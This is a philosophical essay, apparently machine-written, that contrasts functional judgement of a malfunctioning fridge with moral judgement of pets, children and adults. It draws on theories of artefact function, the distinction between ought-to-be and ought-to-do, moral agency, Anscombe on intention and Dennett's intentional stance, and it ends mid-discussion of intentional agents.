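# Why we judge a broken fridge by its function and a child or a pet by moral standards

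## Two ways to judge something that went wrong

When something goes wrong, people judge its cause in two ways. A functional judgement is about how well a thing does what it is for. A fridge that lets milk sour, for example, is faulty. A moral judgement is about whether conduct was right or wrong, and whether the one responsible deserves praise or blame. People judge appliances functionally and adults morally, and they treat young children and pets in ways that partly resemble both. Why people make these distinctions, and whether they are right to, are questions for ethics, the philosophy of action and the philosophy of technology.

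Suppose a family comes home and can't eat the leftover stew they had planned for dinner. The fridge's compressor may have failed overnight, so the stew spoiled. The dog may have pulled the dish off the counter and eaten the stew. The five-year-old, angry about bedtime, may have tipped it into the bin. Or a guest may have taken it home, knowing it was the family's dinner.

The family loses one stew each time, so the size of the loss can't explain why they respond so differently. They call someone to repair the fridge. They shut the dog out of the kitchen and perhaps train it to stay off the counter. They tell the child off, explain that other people needed that food, and have her help with the sandwiches. They blame the guest and are angry with him, expect an apology, and think twice about inviting him again.

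Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, describes much the same pattern at a playground and a dog park. Children or dogs who fight there may get a reprimand, but onlookers don't hold them morally responsible, though a parent may well deserve blame. Scolding a child can sound identical to scolding a dog, but Delon sees a difference because a child will normally grow into someone whom others can hold to account. Adults have to bring her into the practice of holding people to account, which nobody needs to do for a dog, so the standards they apply to her depend partly on what she is starting to become.

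### The fridge falls short of a standard too

People are not the only things that can violate standards. A broken fridge behaves as physics would predict, but when we call it faulty, we are judging it by a standard. Perhaps that standard is only an expectation, and "the fridge ought to be cold" means only that we thought it would be.

Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, gives two examples against this. Someone about to drop a pen may say that it ought to fall. If it somehow hung in the air, nobody would call it a bad pen or complain to the manufacturer about the design. They could make that complaint if the pen released no ink, because a pen ought to write. So an expectation need not involve an evaluation. The second example shows an evaluation without the matching expectation. A driver finds the headlights still on but dim, concludes that the battery is nearly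 flat, and predicts that the car won't start, yet the car still ought to start. Similarly, a family with a very old fridge may expect it to fail any week and still be right to call it broken when it does.

The standard comes from the thing's proper function, which is what it is for, as opposed to whatever else it happens to do or whatever other use people find for it. A fridge also hums, warms the kitchen and holds up drawings, and a fridge that stopped humming would not be worse for it. A malfunction is a failure to do what design or selection fitted things of that kind to do. (Philosophers disagree about what gives a thing its proper function, but a fridge is an easy case on most accounts.)

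Some philosophers deny that standards for objects are norms in the full sense. Vaesen argues against two of them, Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy, who both explain norms through reasons for action. Raz holds that every norm requires some act of persons. On his view, objects have no reasons to do anything, so no norm applies to them. As Vaesen presents Dancy's position, "a knife ought to be sharp" is not normative until it favours some action, such as an engineer's making sharper knives. On views like these, a complaint about the fridge either expresses no norm or is indirectly a complaint about a person.

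The worn-out car is the hardest case for them. It won't start and is a poor means of transport, but no designer has ever built a car that lasts for ever, so it is hard to find a person whose failing we could be judging. Vaesen grants that the examples may not be decisive and settles for the pragmatic claim that talk of norms for artefacts makes better sense of what engineers do and say. This leaves open what norms ultimately are, but people plainly do hold fridges to standards.

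### What ought to be, and what someone ought to do

We therefore judge the fridge and the guest by different kinds of standard. Philosophers distinguish what *ought to be* the case from what someone *ought to do*, a pair of phrases that Vaesen traces to Hector-Neri Castañeda. A sheet of A4 paper ought to be 210 by 297 millimetres, and a guest ought to leave the family's dinner alone. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who made much use of this distinction, called an ought-to-be a "rule of criticism" and an ought-to-do a "rule of action". *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018) repeats these labels. Anyone can criticise a fridge by the first kind of rule, but only something that can follow a rule can act on the second.

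The two ways of judging are connected. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes a trainer who reasons that the trainees ought to show a certain pattern of behaviour, and that the trainers therefore ought to do whatever is likely to bring it about. The trainees come to conform to an ought-to-be because the trainers obey an ought-to-do, and at that stage the trainees need not understand the rule. Their behaviour can be correct or incorrect as an event, without being an action. His example is sorrow for someone who is bereaved, which can be fitting or out of place although nobody decides to feel it. Natural selection can also instil patterns, as it did with the signalling of bees.

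Sellars was explaining how children learn to speak, but his scheme extends fairly easily to pets and appliances. It ought to be that the dog stays off the counter, so the owner ought to train it. It ought to be that the fridge stays cold, so the manufacturer ought to fit a sound compressor. The child is different because, in Sellars's account, she begins by conforming to rules she doesn't understand and later becomes able to criticise herself and other people by them.

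Grammar is a poor guide to which kind of standard a sentence uses. "The fridge ought to keep the stew cold" has the same form as "The guest ought to leave the stew alone". In *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, Schroeder (2010) offers a way to tell them apart, using the example of a man he calls Luckless Larry. Larry has lost his family, his job and his health insurance, and now has kidney disease. It makes sense to say that, if there is any justice, Larry ought to win the lottery, and this means the same as "It ought to be that Larry wins the lottery". But if Larry asks for advice about what he ought to do, nobody will tell him to win the lottery.

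Schroeder calls the ought of justice for Larry *evaluative* and the ought of advice *deliberative*, and he gives the deliberative one five hallmarks:

- it bears directly on what to advise someone;
- it closes that person's deliberation about what to do;
- the person is accountable for not complying;
- it implies that the person is able to comply;
- it has a close tie to obligation.

A fridge is not accountable for breaking down, just as a meeting that ought to start at noon is not accountable for starting late. The fridge differs most sharply from the guest in how inability affects our judgment. A fridge with a dead compressor is a bad fridge because it can't keep anything cold. But if the guest is snowed in and can't bring the dish back tonight, it is no longer true that he ought to, however good it would be to have it.

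The deliberative ought still covers more than morality. A guest who ought to have taken an umbrella but forgot it has been foolish but has wronged nobody. A charge of wrongdoing requires an obligation, and Schroeder points out that people ought to do some things they have no strict obligation to do. They can also have an obligation to do something they ought not to do, because a weightier obligation overrides it.

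Philosophers also dispute whether the word "ought" has two meanings. Schroeder thinks it does. He argues that "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill but "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" cannot, and that the two sentences would be equivalent if "ought" had a single meaning. In *One Ought Too Many*, Finlay and Snedegar (2023) reply with the example of a dating show. The host is about to reveal which contestant has to kiss Lucy, and announces, "Lucy ought to be kissed by… Bill!" Here the sentence does seem to put Bill under an obligation. They hold that "ought" has one meaning and that we always use it to compare a set of relevant alternatives, so changing the alternatives can change the reading. Both sides accept that there are two readings, and the comparison between the fridge and the guest depends only on that.

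A deeper challenge to treating the two standards as separate is that one may be derived from the other. S. Andrew Schroeder (a different philosopher from the Schroeder of Luckless Larry) sets out the appeal of a teleological picture, on which only values are basic and duties are derived from them. Anyone who has justified the values then needs no separate justification for the duties. Vaesen reports a reduction in the opposite direction, on which calling an act right only means that the agent did what he ought to have done. If the teleological picture is correct, the guest's duty and the fridge's standard both come from values, but its defenders would still have to explain why only the guest has duties.

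### Three questions inside the comparison with a pet

People who say that a dog isn't just a thing may mean that we can wrong it, that it acts, or that it can do wrong. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

Kicking a fridge wrongs its owner at most, while kicking a dog seems to wrong the dog itself. A *moral patient* is something that others owe a certain kind of treatment for its own sake; Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, uses the term "moral recipient". Most people would readily count a dog as a moral patient, but a long tradition disagrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* sorts the theories into three families. According to indirect theories, such as those of Aquinas, Descartes and Kant, we should not harm animals because of what cruelty does to human beings. Direct but unequal theories give animals some consideration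 of their own but a lower standing than ours, and moral equality theories reject that lower standing. The direct but unequal theories rely on the idea that moral status comes in degrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* also distinguishes full moral status from lesser degrees of it.

An *intentional agent* represents how things are, has goals, and acts on the two together. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, begins by distinguishing what an agent does from what merely happens to it. She then gives the standard account, which goes back to Hume, on which a reason for acting combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", typically a desire. In her example, someone goes to the library because they want to read *Anna Karenina* and believe that the library has it. The dog fits this account if it wants the stew and believes the stew is on the counter.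 The fridge's warming merely happens to it. Donald Davidson, however, held that beliefs and desires require complex language, which would rule out the dog.

A *moral agent* is something that can have obligations and that others can blame for breaching them. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma sets out what he takes to be the common view. People and dogs both act, while a tree grows leaves without acting. A moral agent must be able to act, but it must also be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Himma says that knowing right from wrong requires several abilities: to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", to grasp at least the basic moral principles, to recognize which facts make a principle relevant, and to apply it correctly in plain cases. A dog that works out how to reach some stew it wants has shown none of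 these abilities. Whether dogs have some simpler capacity that would be enough is disputed, and Delon cites the ethologist Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce, who count animals as moral agents within their own communities.

The three classes overlap but are not the same. A newborn baby is a moral patient long before she is any kind of moral agent. According to Haksar, it seems that nobody could be a moral agent without also being a moral recipient, unless "moral agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations.

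The table gives the most common answer for each of the four causes of the lost dinner.

| Cause | Can anyone wrong it? | Can it act intentionally? | Can it do wrong? | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | No | No | No | Repair |
| Dog | Yes (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) | Training |
| Five-year-old | Yes | Yes | Only in part (disputed) | Correction |
| Adult guest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blame |

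### The order of decisions

Someone judging a mishap can save work by taking the questions in order. The first is which standard applies: did the thing fall short of how it ought to be, or did somebody fail to do what he ought to have done? The second is whether the supposed culprit acted intentionally. The fridge did not, so it receives only a functional judgement, though there may be more to ask about whoever serviced it last. The third is whether the culprit had an obligation, and here most people stop judging the dog and turn to the person who left the dish within its reach. The fourth is whether anyone still under suspicion has an excuse or an exemption. An excuse removes blame for one act but leaves the agent open to blame in general, as when the guest picked up the wrong dish by mistake. An exemption means that others cannot blame the agent at all, either temporarily or permanently;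 a guest delirious with fever might have one, and so, perhaps, might a child of five. The response comes last because repair, training, correction and blame each depend on the earlier answers. So does the choice between resenting what a person did and taking what P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude, in which one sees him as a case to manage.

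## Finding the standard a broken thing fails to meet

A silent fridge full of warm milk isn't necessarily malfunctioning, because someone may have unplugged it. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, gives a definition that deals with such cases. An artefact (a thing people make for a purpose) malfunctions if it fails to perform its intended function when a competent person tries to use it for that function in conditions that suit its design. The function must also be physically possible to perform.

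A car with an empty tank doesn't malfunction when it fails to start, and neither does a computer that a two-year-old is trying to use. Baker also discusses an amulet meant to protect its owner and harm her enemies. Baker accepts that the amulet has this function and never performs it, but doesn't call that a malfunction because no amulet could do such a thing. The unplugged fridge is like the car with no fuel. If the fridge has power and its door is closed but the milk still goes off, it has malfunctioned.

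The definition assumes we already know what the fridge is for. Philosophers have three main accounts of what gives a thing its function, and the accounts differ on whether a fridge that can't cool anything still has the function of cooling.

### Where a function comes from

An engineer could take the fridge apart and list everything it can do without learning which item on the list is its function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, makes this point with an electric guitar. A guitarist can play licks on it or smash loudspeakers with it, and either use may be rational for someone who wants the result, but a guitar isn't for smashing loudspeakers. To find out what it is for, we have to look beyond the guitar itself, to things such as its history, designers or users.

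A thing also has to keep its function when it breaks. A worn-out light bulb is still for giving light. *The Strangeness of Functions*, a book chapter about functions in biology, says that a good theory should explain how a trait can have a function it cannot perform.

The most familiar theory is that a thing gets its function from its designer's intention. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains, someone who designs a hammer and intends it to deliver hard blows immediately gives it that function. The theory easily explains why a broken fridge still has a function. Its designers meant it to keep food cold, and the compressor's failure didn't change that intention. A prototype that never works can have a function for the same reason.

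The problem is that intentions are too easy to form. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. If intention were enough, the result would be a spacecraft, though presumably a malfunctioning one. Users have intentions too. Someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe intends the heel to work as a hammer, so the theory has to explain why a heel that snaps is not a broken hammer. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas try to repair the theory by requiring designers to have a plan for using the thing, good grounds for believing that the plan will work, and some way of passing it on to users. The matchstick designer fails the second requirement. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, thinks the appeal to the maker's intentions cannot be repaired and turns to history instead.

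The historical approach owes much to Larry Wright, who proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Fridges are in kitchens because they keep food cold, not because they hum, so Wright's formula separates a function from a side effect without mentioning anyone's intentions. It works less well for broken things. A broken fridge doesn't keep food cold, so it fails the second condition, and if we apply the formula to this one fridge, it seems to have lost its function.

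Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this by looking at a thing's ancestors. Manufacturers kept copying earlier fridges because those kept food cold, and that history gives this fridge its function. A failed compressor doesn't change the history, so the fridge is still supposed to cool. Hearts get their function in much the same way, through natural selection. One objection is that William Harvey knew the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so "function" can't mean anything about selection. Millikan replies that she is explaining what functions are, not what people mean by the word. Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what makes something a function.

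The first fridge is harder to explain because it wasn't copied from earlier fridges. Millikan answers that some things get their functions from whatever produces them. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has shown before, but the new shade is still for camouflage because the colour-changing mechanism is for camouflage. Human intentions, she thinks, have the function of producing things that fulfil them, so the first fridge was for cooling because its inventor intended it to cool. The designer's intention therefore determines what a new invention is for, while history determines what later copies are for. Fertility talismans are a bigger problem for the theory. It is hard to deny that they are for fertility, but success isn't why people have copied them for centuries, so they seem to lack the history of success that the theory requires.

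The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes a different objection to selection theories, made by Paul Davies. If a thing must perform a function to be a heart, then a thing that can't pump isn't a heart, so it can't be a malfunctioning heart. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that structure also helps determine whether something is a heart. The same reply works for the fridge, because we can still recognise it as a fridge by its structure when it is warm inside.

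The third theory, from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), defines a part's function as its contribution to something a larger system can do. Pistons help a car carry people, and a compressor helps a fridge cool. This definition doesn't depend on history or intention. It also leaves no room for malfunction, which Cummins accepts. On his account, a heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood isn't failing at its function, because it no longer has that function. His theory also assigns functions to parts that contribute to disease or death, which some philosophers count as a strength and others as a sign that the theory doesn't fit biology.

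Cummins therefore fails the test, but he was trying to explain how complicated things do what they do. A repairer needs to know what the compressor contributes before she can see why its failure matters. But Cummins gives her no reason to treat the warm fridge as the one that has gone wrong, and for that she relies on what the whole appliance is for. Beth Preston accepts both kinds of function for this reason. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but it can also function as a saucer under a potted plant. For an ordinary fridge, it hardly matters whether designers or history determine its function, since both make cooling its function. It does matter for talismans and prototypes, and for human beings, who have a history of selection but, unless there is a creator, no designer.

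### Reasons to use it and reasons not to

We can identify the standard a broken fridge fails to meet from its function, but that doesn't explain what we are doing when we hold the fridge to that standard. In *The normativity of artefacts*, the philosopher Maarten Franssen argues that we are talking about reasons people have. He borrows Jonathan Dancy's broad idea of the normative, on which a normative fact is the fact that something about the world matters to what someone should do, believe or want.

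His analysis goes by steps. A first attempt might be that a good drill has features that give people a reason to use it. But someone with nothing to drill has no such reason, however good the drill is. So Franssen makes the reason depend on what the user wants. If we write "K" for a kind of artefact and "K-ing" for what people use it to do, he arrives at roughly these two definitions:

- **x is a good K:** x has features that give anyone who wants the result of K-ing a reason to use x for K-ing.
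- **x is a malfunctioning K:** x has features that give people a reason not to use x for K-ing.

The words "for K-ing" matter in the second definition. Franssen's example is a burnt-out iron. Its owner has a reason not to iron with it, but no reason to stop using it altogether, because it makes an excellent paperweight. It may even be a better paperweight than a working iron, since nobody will need to take it off the papers to iron with it.

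The reason not to use a broken thing doesn't have to be decisive. Franssen imagines a bank robber whose gun has jammed. The robber may still do well to take it, because waving it will probably be enough. Only someone who definitely wants to fire a bullet has a conclusive reason to leave it behind.

Franssen then adds that a good K gives a reason to use it only to someone who knows how to use it and has the necessary abilities, in suitable circumstances. A good car gives an adult with shopping to do a reason to drive it, but it gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive herself to school. Baker's definition includes a similar condition by referring to a competent operator.

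Franssen adds to the second definition the requirement that a malfunctioning K must be a K, and the object's design history settles whether it is. Without this requirement, a sugar cube would count as a malfunctioning aeroplane, because it has features that give everyone a reason not to fly to Dublin in it. Similarly, a screwdriver that won't open a tin of paint is unsuitable as a tin opener, but it isn't a broken one. Performing well doesn't change what kind of thing an object is either. In a later essay, *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts*, Franssen compares a nutcracker with a rock that cracks nuts equally well. The nutcracker is a good nutcracker. The rock is good for cracking nuts, but that doesn't make it a nutcracker or a good rock.

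The fridge in this kitchen is distinct from the model that the shop sells. Philosophers call the individual object a *token* and the model a *type*. Either can be good or poor independently of the other, so a model may be excellent even if every remaining example has worn out. Malfunction nearly always belongs to tokens. If no copy of a supposed new corkscrew had ever drawn a cork, people would start to doubt that it was a corkscrew. But if the designer can point to a missing part, they may accept that the type is sound and this token is malfunctioning. Because of its design, an object can perform very badly and still count as one of its kind. Franssen once owned a pair of nail scissors that were practically useless, and he still counts them as nail scissors, only extremely poor ones.

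Franssen's account helps explain our judgement of Vaesen's worn-out car, for which no designer was to blame. It treats the judgement as being about the driver, who has a reason to take the bus instead.

Franssen's definition of malfunction looks too broad. If a fridge keeps milk cold but doubles the electricity bill, its owner also has a reason not to use it for cooling, yet nobody would call it broken. To exclude this case, we have to add that the thing can't do what its designers meant it to do, which Franssen elsewhere describes as the usual sense of malfunction.

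### Is the malfunction really in the fridge?

If malfunction is only a matter of what people want and intend, perhaps there is no malfunction in the fridge itself. The same physical laws apply to working and broken compressors. Baker calls such theories deflationary and illustrates them with the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after its left wing was damaged during launch.

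According to Peter van Inwagen, no shuttle ever existed. There were only tiny particles "arranged space-shuttle-wise", and later the same particles arranged otherwise. On a view Baker draws from the work of David Lewis, there was a shuttle, but it was nothing more than those particles. On both views, nothing went out of existence when Columbia broke up. We just stopped calling the particles a shuttle. On these views, that the event was a malfunction is also a fact about our concepts and interests, because particles have no standards to violate.

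Baker thinks this is mistaken. Particles can make up a shuttle without being identical to it, because the two can survive different things. In this case, the particles survived the accident that destroyed the shuttle. Something is a clock because it is for telling the time, whatever it is made of, and anything that is essentially for something can fail at it. She accepts that a world without minds would have no clocks. But it would have no debts or driving licences either, and a person who owes money really owes it. She finds it absurd to treat only mind-independent things as real, because that would put carburettors in the same class as after-images.

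Deflationists reply that we believe in fridges and shuttles because dividing the world up that way suits human purposes, and that we have no particular reason to expect reality to be divided along the same lines. Baker's comparison with debts won't persuade anyone who is equally deflationary about debts. She does show that her opponents must reinterpret what engineers say, but van Inwagen is willing to do that, and on his paraphrase we still say something true when we say that the shuttle broke up.

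This disagreement makes little practical difference to someone whose fridge has stopped cooling. Both sides can agree that "the fridge is malfunctioning" is true, and that it wouldn't apply in a world where nobody had ever wanted anything. Even if Baker is right that the malfunction is as real as the fridge, it doesn't follow that the fridge has done anything wrong.

### Who has the reasons

On Franssen's analysis, every reason that a broken hammer provides is a reason for somebody else. The carpenter has a reason to pick up another one, and the manufacturer may have a reason to change the design. The hammer has no reason to do anything, because, as Franssen puts it, artefacts "do not act for reasons; only people do". (Whether a thermostat might be an exception is a question about intentional action.)

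Taken literally, "the fridge ought to keep the milk cold" is a mistake, because it sounds as if the fridge had a reason to do so. Franssen suggests the speaker means that she is justified in expecting the fridge to do this. She may have evidence that it will, such as the testing that went into the design, or she may have a right to the fridge's performance because someone told her it would work. When a maker sells a product for a particular purpose, the maker's predictions about it have the force of a promise to the buyer.

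This affects what makers owe. A man who sits on a chair that collapses can complain to the people who sold it as a chair, but if he sits on a cardboard box and it collapses, he can only blame himself. Franssen concludes that designers have a moral obligation to have good grounds for what they believe about their products. A manufacturer who merely guesses that a fridge will cope with hot summers therefore seems to have done something wrong, even if the guess is right. Users also have an obligation not to put other people at risk, and makers should warn them about dangerous uses. Legal liability for defective products is a separate question.

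The promise also helps Franssen deal with Vaesen's example of the driver with a flat battery. She has no evidence that the car will start, but a promise can bind someone even when we fully expect him to break it. But a twenty-year-old fridge whose manufacturer has gone out of business is still malfunctioning when it stops cooling, even though there may be no promise left for anyone to keep. So the promise is better at explaining when a buyer may complain than what a malfunction is.

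A malfunction does not by itself give anyone a moral reason to act. A broken appliance may be dangerous, but so may a working one, and the duty not to kill one's neighbour does not depend on how good the knife is. We should therefore expect some products to be good of their kind but bad in another way. Franssen (2014), in *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly… and the Poor*, argues that an artefact can be morally bad because of its design. He has in mind cases like an efficient instrument of torture, which works well but which people have reason to get rid of.

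### Could a wrongdoer be a malfunctioning human being?

So far we have assumed that the fridge and the guest who took the stew are judged by different standards. According to an old and serious argument, the two standards are fundamentally the same, and moral judgement is functional judgement applied to human beings.

In *Good and Evil*, Geach (1956) argues that "good" is always an *attributive* adjective, which means that something can only be good as a thing of some kind. "Red" is not attributive. A red car is both red and a car, and we could establish the two facts separately if one person saw the colour of a distant object and a colour-blind friend with better eyesight saw that it was a car. "Big" is attributive, because a big flea is big only for a flea and is not a big animal. Likewise, two people could never discover that something is a good car by one finding out that it is good and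 the other that it is a car.

"Good" can have the same meaning even when the standard changes with the thing we're judging. Geach compares it to "the square of". That phrase has one meaning, although there is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square. Once we know which number to square, we can work out the answer. In the same way, once we know what a fridge is, we can work out what a good fridge is.

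According to Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, Geach and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson both use this point against consequentialism, which they argue can't be formulated without the idea that some things are simply good. Thomson observes that there are good people, good tennis players and good toasters, but denies that we can infer from this that they all share a single property of goodness. If she is right, "a good person" has to mean something like "good as a human being", which naturally raises the question of what human beings are for.

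In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what work is characteristic of a human being. A flute player and a carpenter each have characteristic work, and each is good if he does it well. Eyes and hands have their work too, so Aristotle thinks it would be strange if a human being had none. This work can't be growth, which plants share, or perception, which other animals share. He concludes that it is activity guided by reason, and that a good human being does this well, which means virtuously.

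Philippa Foot revived the idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001), without relying on a designer. We judge living things by how their kind lives. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so something is wrong with a wolf that eats its share but doesn't join the hunt. Humans need to be able to trust one another, so someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him has the same general sort of defect. On this view, the guest who took the stew is defective, much as the fridge is.

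One reply to Geach is that "good" may have uses he doesn't describe. An instrument of torture is bad even if it works well, so "bad" here doesn't seem to mean "bad as an instrument". Geach could answer that we are condemning the people who make and use it, because making and using it are bad human acts. That answer is reasonable, so the reply doesn't settle the matter.

A more damaging question is where the human function comes from. None of the three theories of function provides what the argument needs. The designer theory would need a creator. Selection gives our organs functions related to survival and reproduction, and a man who deceives many women may do very well by that measure. Cummins's theory has no room for malfunction, so vice can't be a malfunction under it. Foot's own account is based on what a species needs to live in its characteristic way, but cruelty to outsiders is also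 quite characteristic of human beings. If we leave cruelty out of the standard because it is no part of living well, we seem to be using moral judgement to find the standard that was supposed to explain moral judgement. Foot's defenders can reply that we also need some understanding of a wolf's life before we can identify its defects. They still have to show that a full understanding of human life would favour kindness, and Geach himself admits that getting from "man" to "good man" is much harder than making the same step for other kinds of thing.

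A short-sighted person falls below a standard for human beings, but nobody blames her for it. Foot knows this, and she reserves moral evaluation for the will, meaning what a person chooses and intends. So even if moral judgement is a kind of functional judgement, we still have to ask whether the guest acted intentionally and whether he could have recognised a reason to leave the dish alone, and neither question arises for the compressor.

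Geach's own account leads to the same conclusion. Calling something a good burglar or a good chess move affects only people who want one. But everyone has to choose how to act, so telling someone that what he is about to do is a bad human act bears on his own choice. Calling the fridge bad gives its owner a reason to replace it, but when we tell the guest that taking the stew would be wrong, we offer the guest himself a reason. He can ask why he shouldn't take it, and Geach thinks this is a fair question and that "you mustn't" is no rational answer to it.

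## Deciding whether something acted intentionally

When milk goes off in the fridge, we explain it by finding a cause, such as a failed compressor, which has no reason for failing. But if we ask a guest why he took our stew, he can answer by giving his reason, even if it is a bad one.

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional action using the question we put to the guest. An action is intentional if "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question doesn't apply if a noise startles the guest and he knocks a cup off the table. He can tell us why it happened, but only by giving a cause. Nor does it apply to the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep, because they have no reason for it. Someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" also rejects the question.

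An act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A guest who takes the wrong dish home knows that he is taking a dish and can say why, but if we ask why he is taking the family's dinner, he will say he didn't know he was. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills it to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a further description of what he is doing intentionally. A different man might know about the poison, not care, and say he was only doing his job. Poisoning people is not part of his reason for pumping, so on Anscombe's definition he doesn't do it intentionally, although she doubts that people can settle what they intend just by saying so. We would still blame him, so blame doesn't depend on intention alone.

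People also do some things for no reason, such as drumming their fingers. Anscombe thinks that someone who answers "no particular reason" still accepts the question "Why?", just as "none" is a proper answer to how much money someone has in his pocket. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison fails because "none" gives an amount, zero, while "no reason" corrects the questioner for assuming there was a reason. If O'Brien is right, "Why?" doesn't apply to everything people do intentionally, and it usually applies to adults only because they rarely act without seeing something in favour of it. The test is still a good guide to the lost dinner, since people rarely take a stew for no reason.

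Someone can also have one reason for an act but do it for another. Suppose the guest was hungry and also wanted to annoy his host, but took the stew only because he was hungry. Either motive would make sense of what he did. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the guest acted for the reason whose belief and desire caused him to take the stew. According to *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009), the standard account of this type does not require an agent to be free or rational.

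The belief and desire have to cause the movement in the right way. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man he is holding on a rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused him to drop the man, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is.

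A dog can't tell us its reason for acting. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020), an article about Anscombe and Wittgenstein, quotes Anscombe's view that animals can still have intentions without any distinct way of expressing them. A cat's movements as it stalks a bird don't express an intention, she says, any more than a car's stalling expresses that it is about to stop. If she is right, we need another way to find out whether an animal has an intention.

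### Three ways to predict behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we look at how we predict what a thing will do. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move. She can take any of three "stances" towards it:

- **Physical stance:** she works out what it will do from its physical state and the laws of nature.
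- **Design stance:** she assumes that it has a certain design and that every part does its job, and predicts the behaviour that its design calls for.
- **Intentional stance:** she assumes that it has certain goals and information, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given both.

A person playing chess against a computer would take far too long to predict its moves by tracing its electrical states, and Dennett thought that even the designers of the best programs could no longer follow them from the design stance. Her best hope of predicting the moves is to ask what a good player would do. She can change stance with her role, taking the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it.

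Dennett (1981) explains in *True Believers* how to use the intentional stance on something unfamiliar. We first assume it has true beliefs about anything that matters to it and that it has had a chance to notice. We also assume it has obvious desires, such as for food, comfort and survival, and predict that it will act on its beliefs to satisfy them. If we attribute a false belief to it, we need to explain how the mistake came about.

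The design stance saves work. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. But this works only while the clock functions as its makers intended. We have to go back to physics to predict what it will do when filled with liquid helium. Dennett says that we can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance, unless somebody designed the thing to fail.

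*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) identifies an ambiguity in Dennett's design stance. Sometimes he means only that we assign functions to a thing's parts, and sometimes that we also imagine a designer and reconstruct her reasons. Someone repairing a fridge may well reconstruct the engineers' reasons when she wonders why they put a heater behind the freezer. Her explanation then includes the engineers' beliefs and goals, not the fridge's.

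### The thermostat and the dog

Suppose a fridge thermostat is set to 4°C. When the air around its sensor gets a little warmer than that, a switch closes and the compressor starts. When the air gets a little colder, the switch opens and the compressor stops. From this we can predict that the compressor will run longer in a heatwave and constantly if someone leaves the door open. A bowl of hot soup next to the sensor will also start the compressor, even if the rest of the fridge is cold.

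We gain no new predictions by saying instead that the thermostat wants the fridge to be at 4°C and that the soup has made it falsely believe the fridge is too warm. This description also leads us to a wrong prediction when the thermostat breaks. If the switch sticks shut, we can predict from physics that the compressor will keep running and freeze the lettuce, but a thermostat that wanted 4°C and believed the fridge was at 1°C would turn the compressor off. We could explain the result by saying that the thermostat now wants the lettuce frozen, but we would think of that only after finding it frozen.

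A dog is different because we can predict what it will do from what it wants and believes. Dennett asks us to predict what a mouse will do if it can see a cat beside one hole and cheese beside another. We can say it will go towards the cheese without knowing anything about its nerves or training. Similarly, suppose the dog sees someone put stew on the counter and leave the kitchen. If it wants the stew and believes the stew is on the counter, we can expect it to go there, climb on a chair if there is one, and go round the other way if a box blocks its path. If it saw someone move the dish to the table, we should expect it to try the table.

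The dog's belief matters as well as its desire. If someone seals the stew in a box so the dog can't smell it, and moves it while the dog is outside, we should expect the dog to look first where it last saw the stew. We couldn't predict this just from knowing that dogs are built to seek food, or just from knowing where the stew is. In principle a physicist could predict each movement from the state of the dog's body, but nobody can do this in practice.

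*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) gives a better reason to talk about the dog's goals than our ignorance of its brain. Bennett calls it the unity condition. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we don't need to mention what the animal wants. Other animals seek food in many ways and respond to many sights, sounds and smells. Their movements may have nothing in common except that each is likely to get them food. We are entitled to attribute that goal to them because we would otherwise miss what unites these episodes.

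Animals make mistakes, so Bennett allows for cases that only resemble ones where food is available. A dog may jump up for an empty dish because it looks like a full one. But if a dog jumped up whenever it heard a dish clink, and did nothing else to get food, a simple trigger would explain its behaviour. So we need evidence of how a particular animal behaves to decide whether it meets the condition.

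### What an intentional agent needs

The philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent, in a minimal sense, as something that has representational states that play the part of beliefs, motivational states that play the part of desires or goals, and the ability to act on both. Altehenger and Menges (2024) adopt these conditions in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*.

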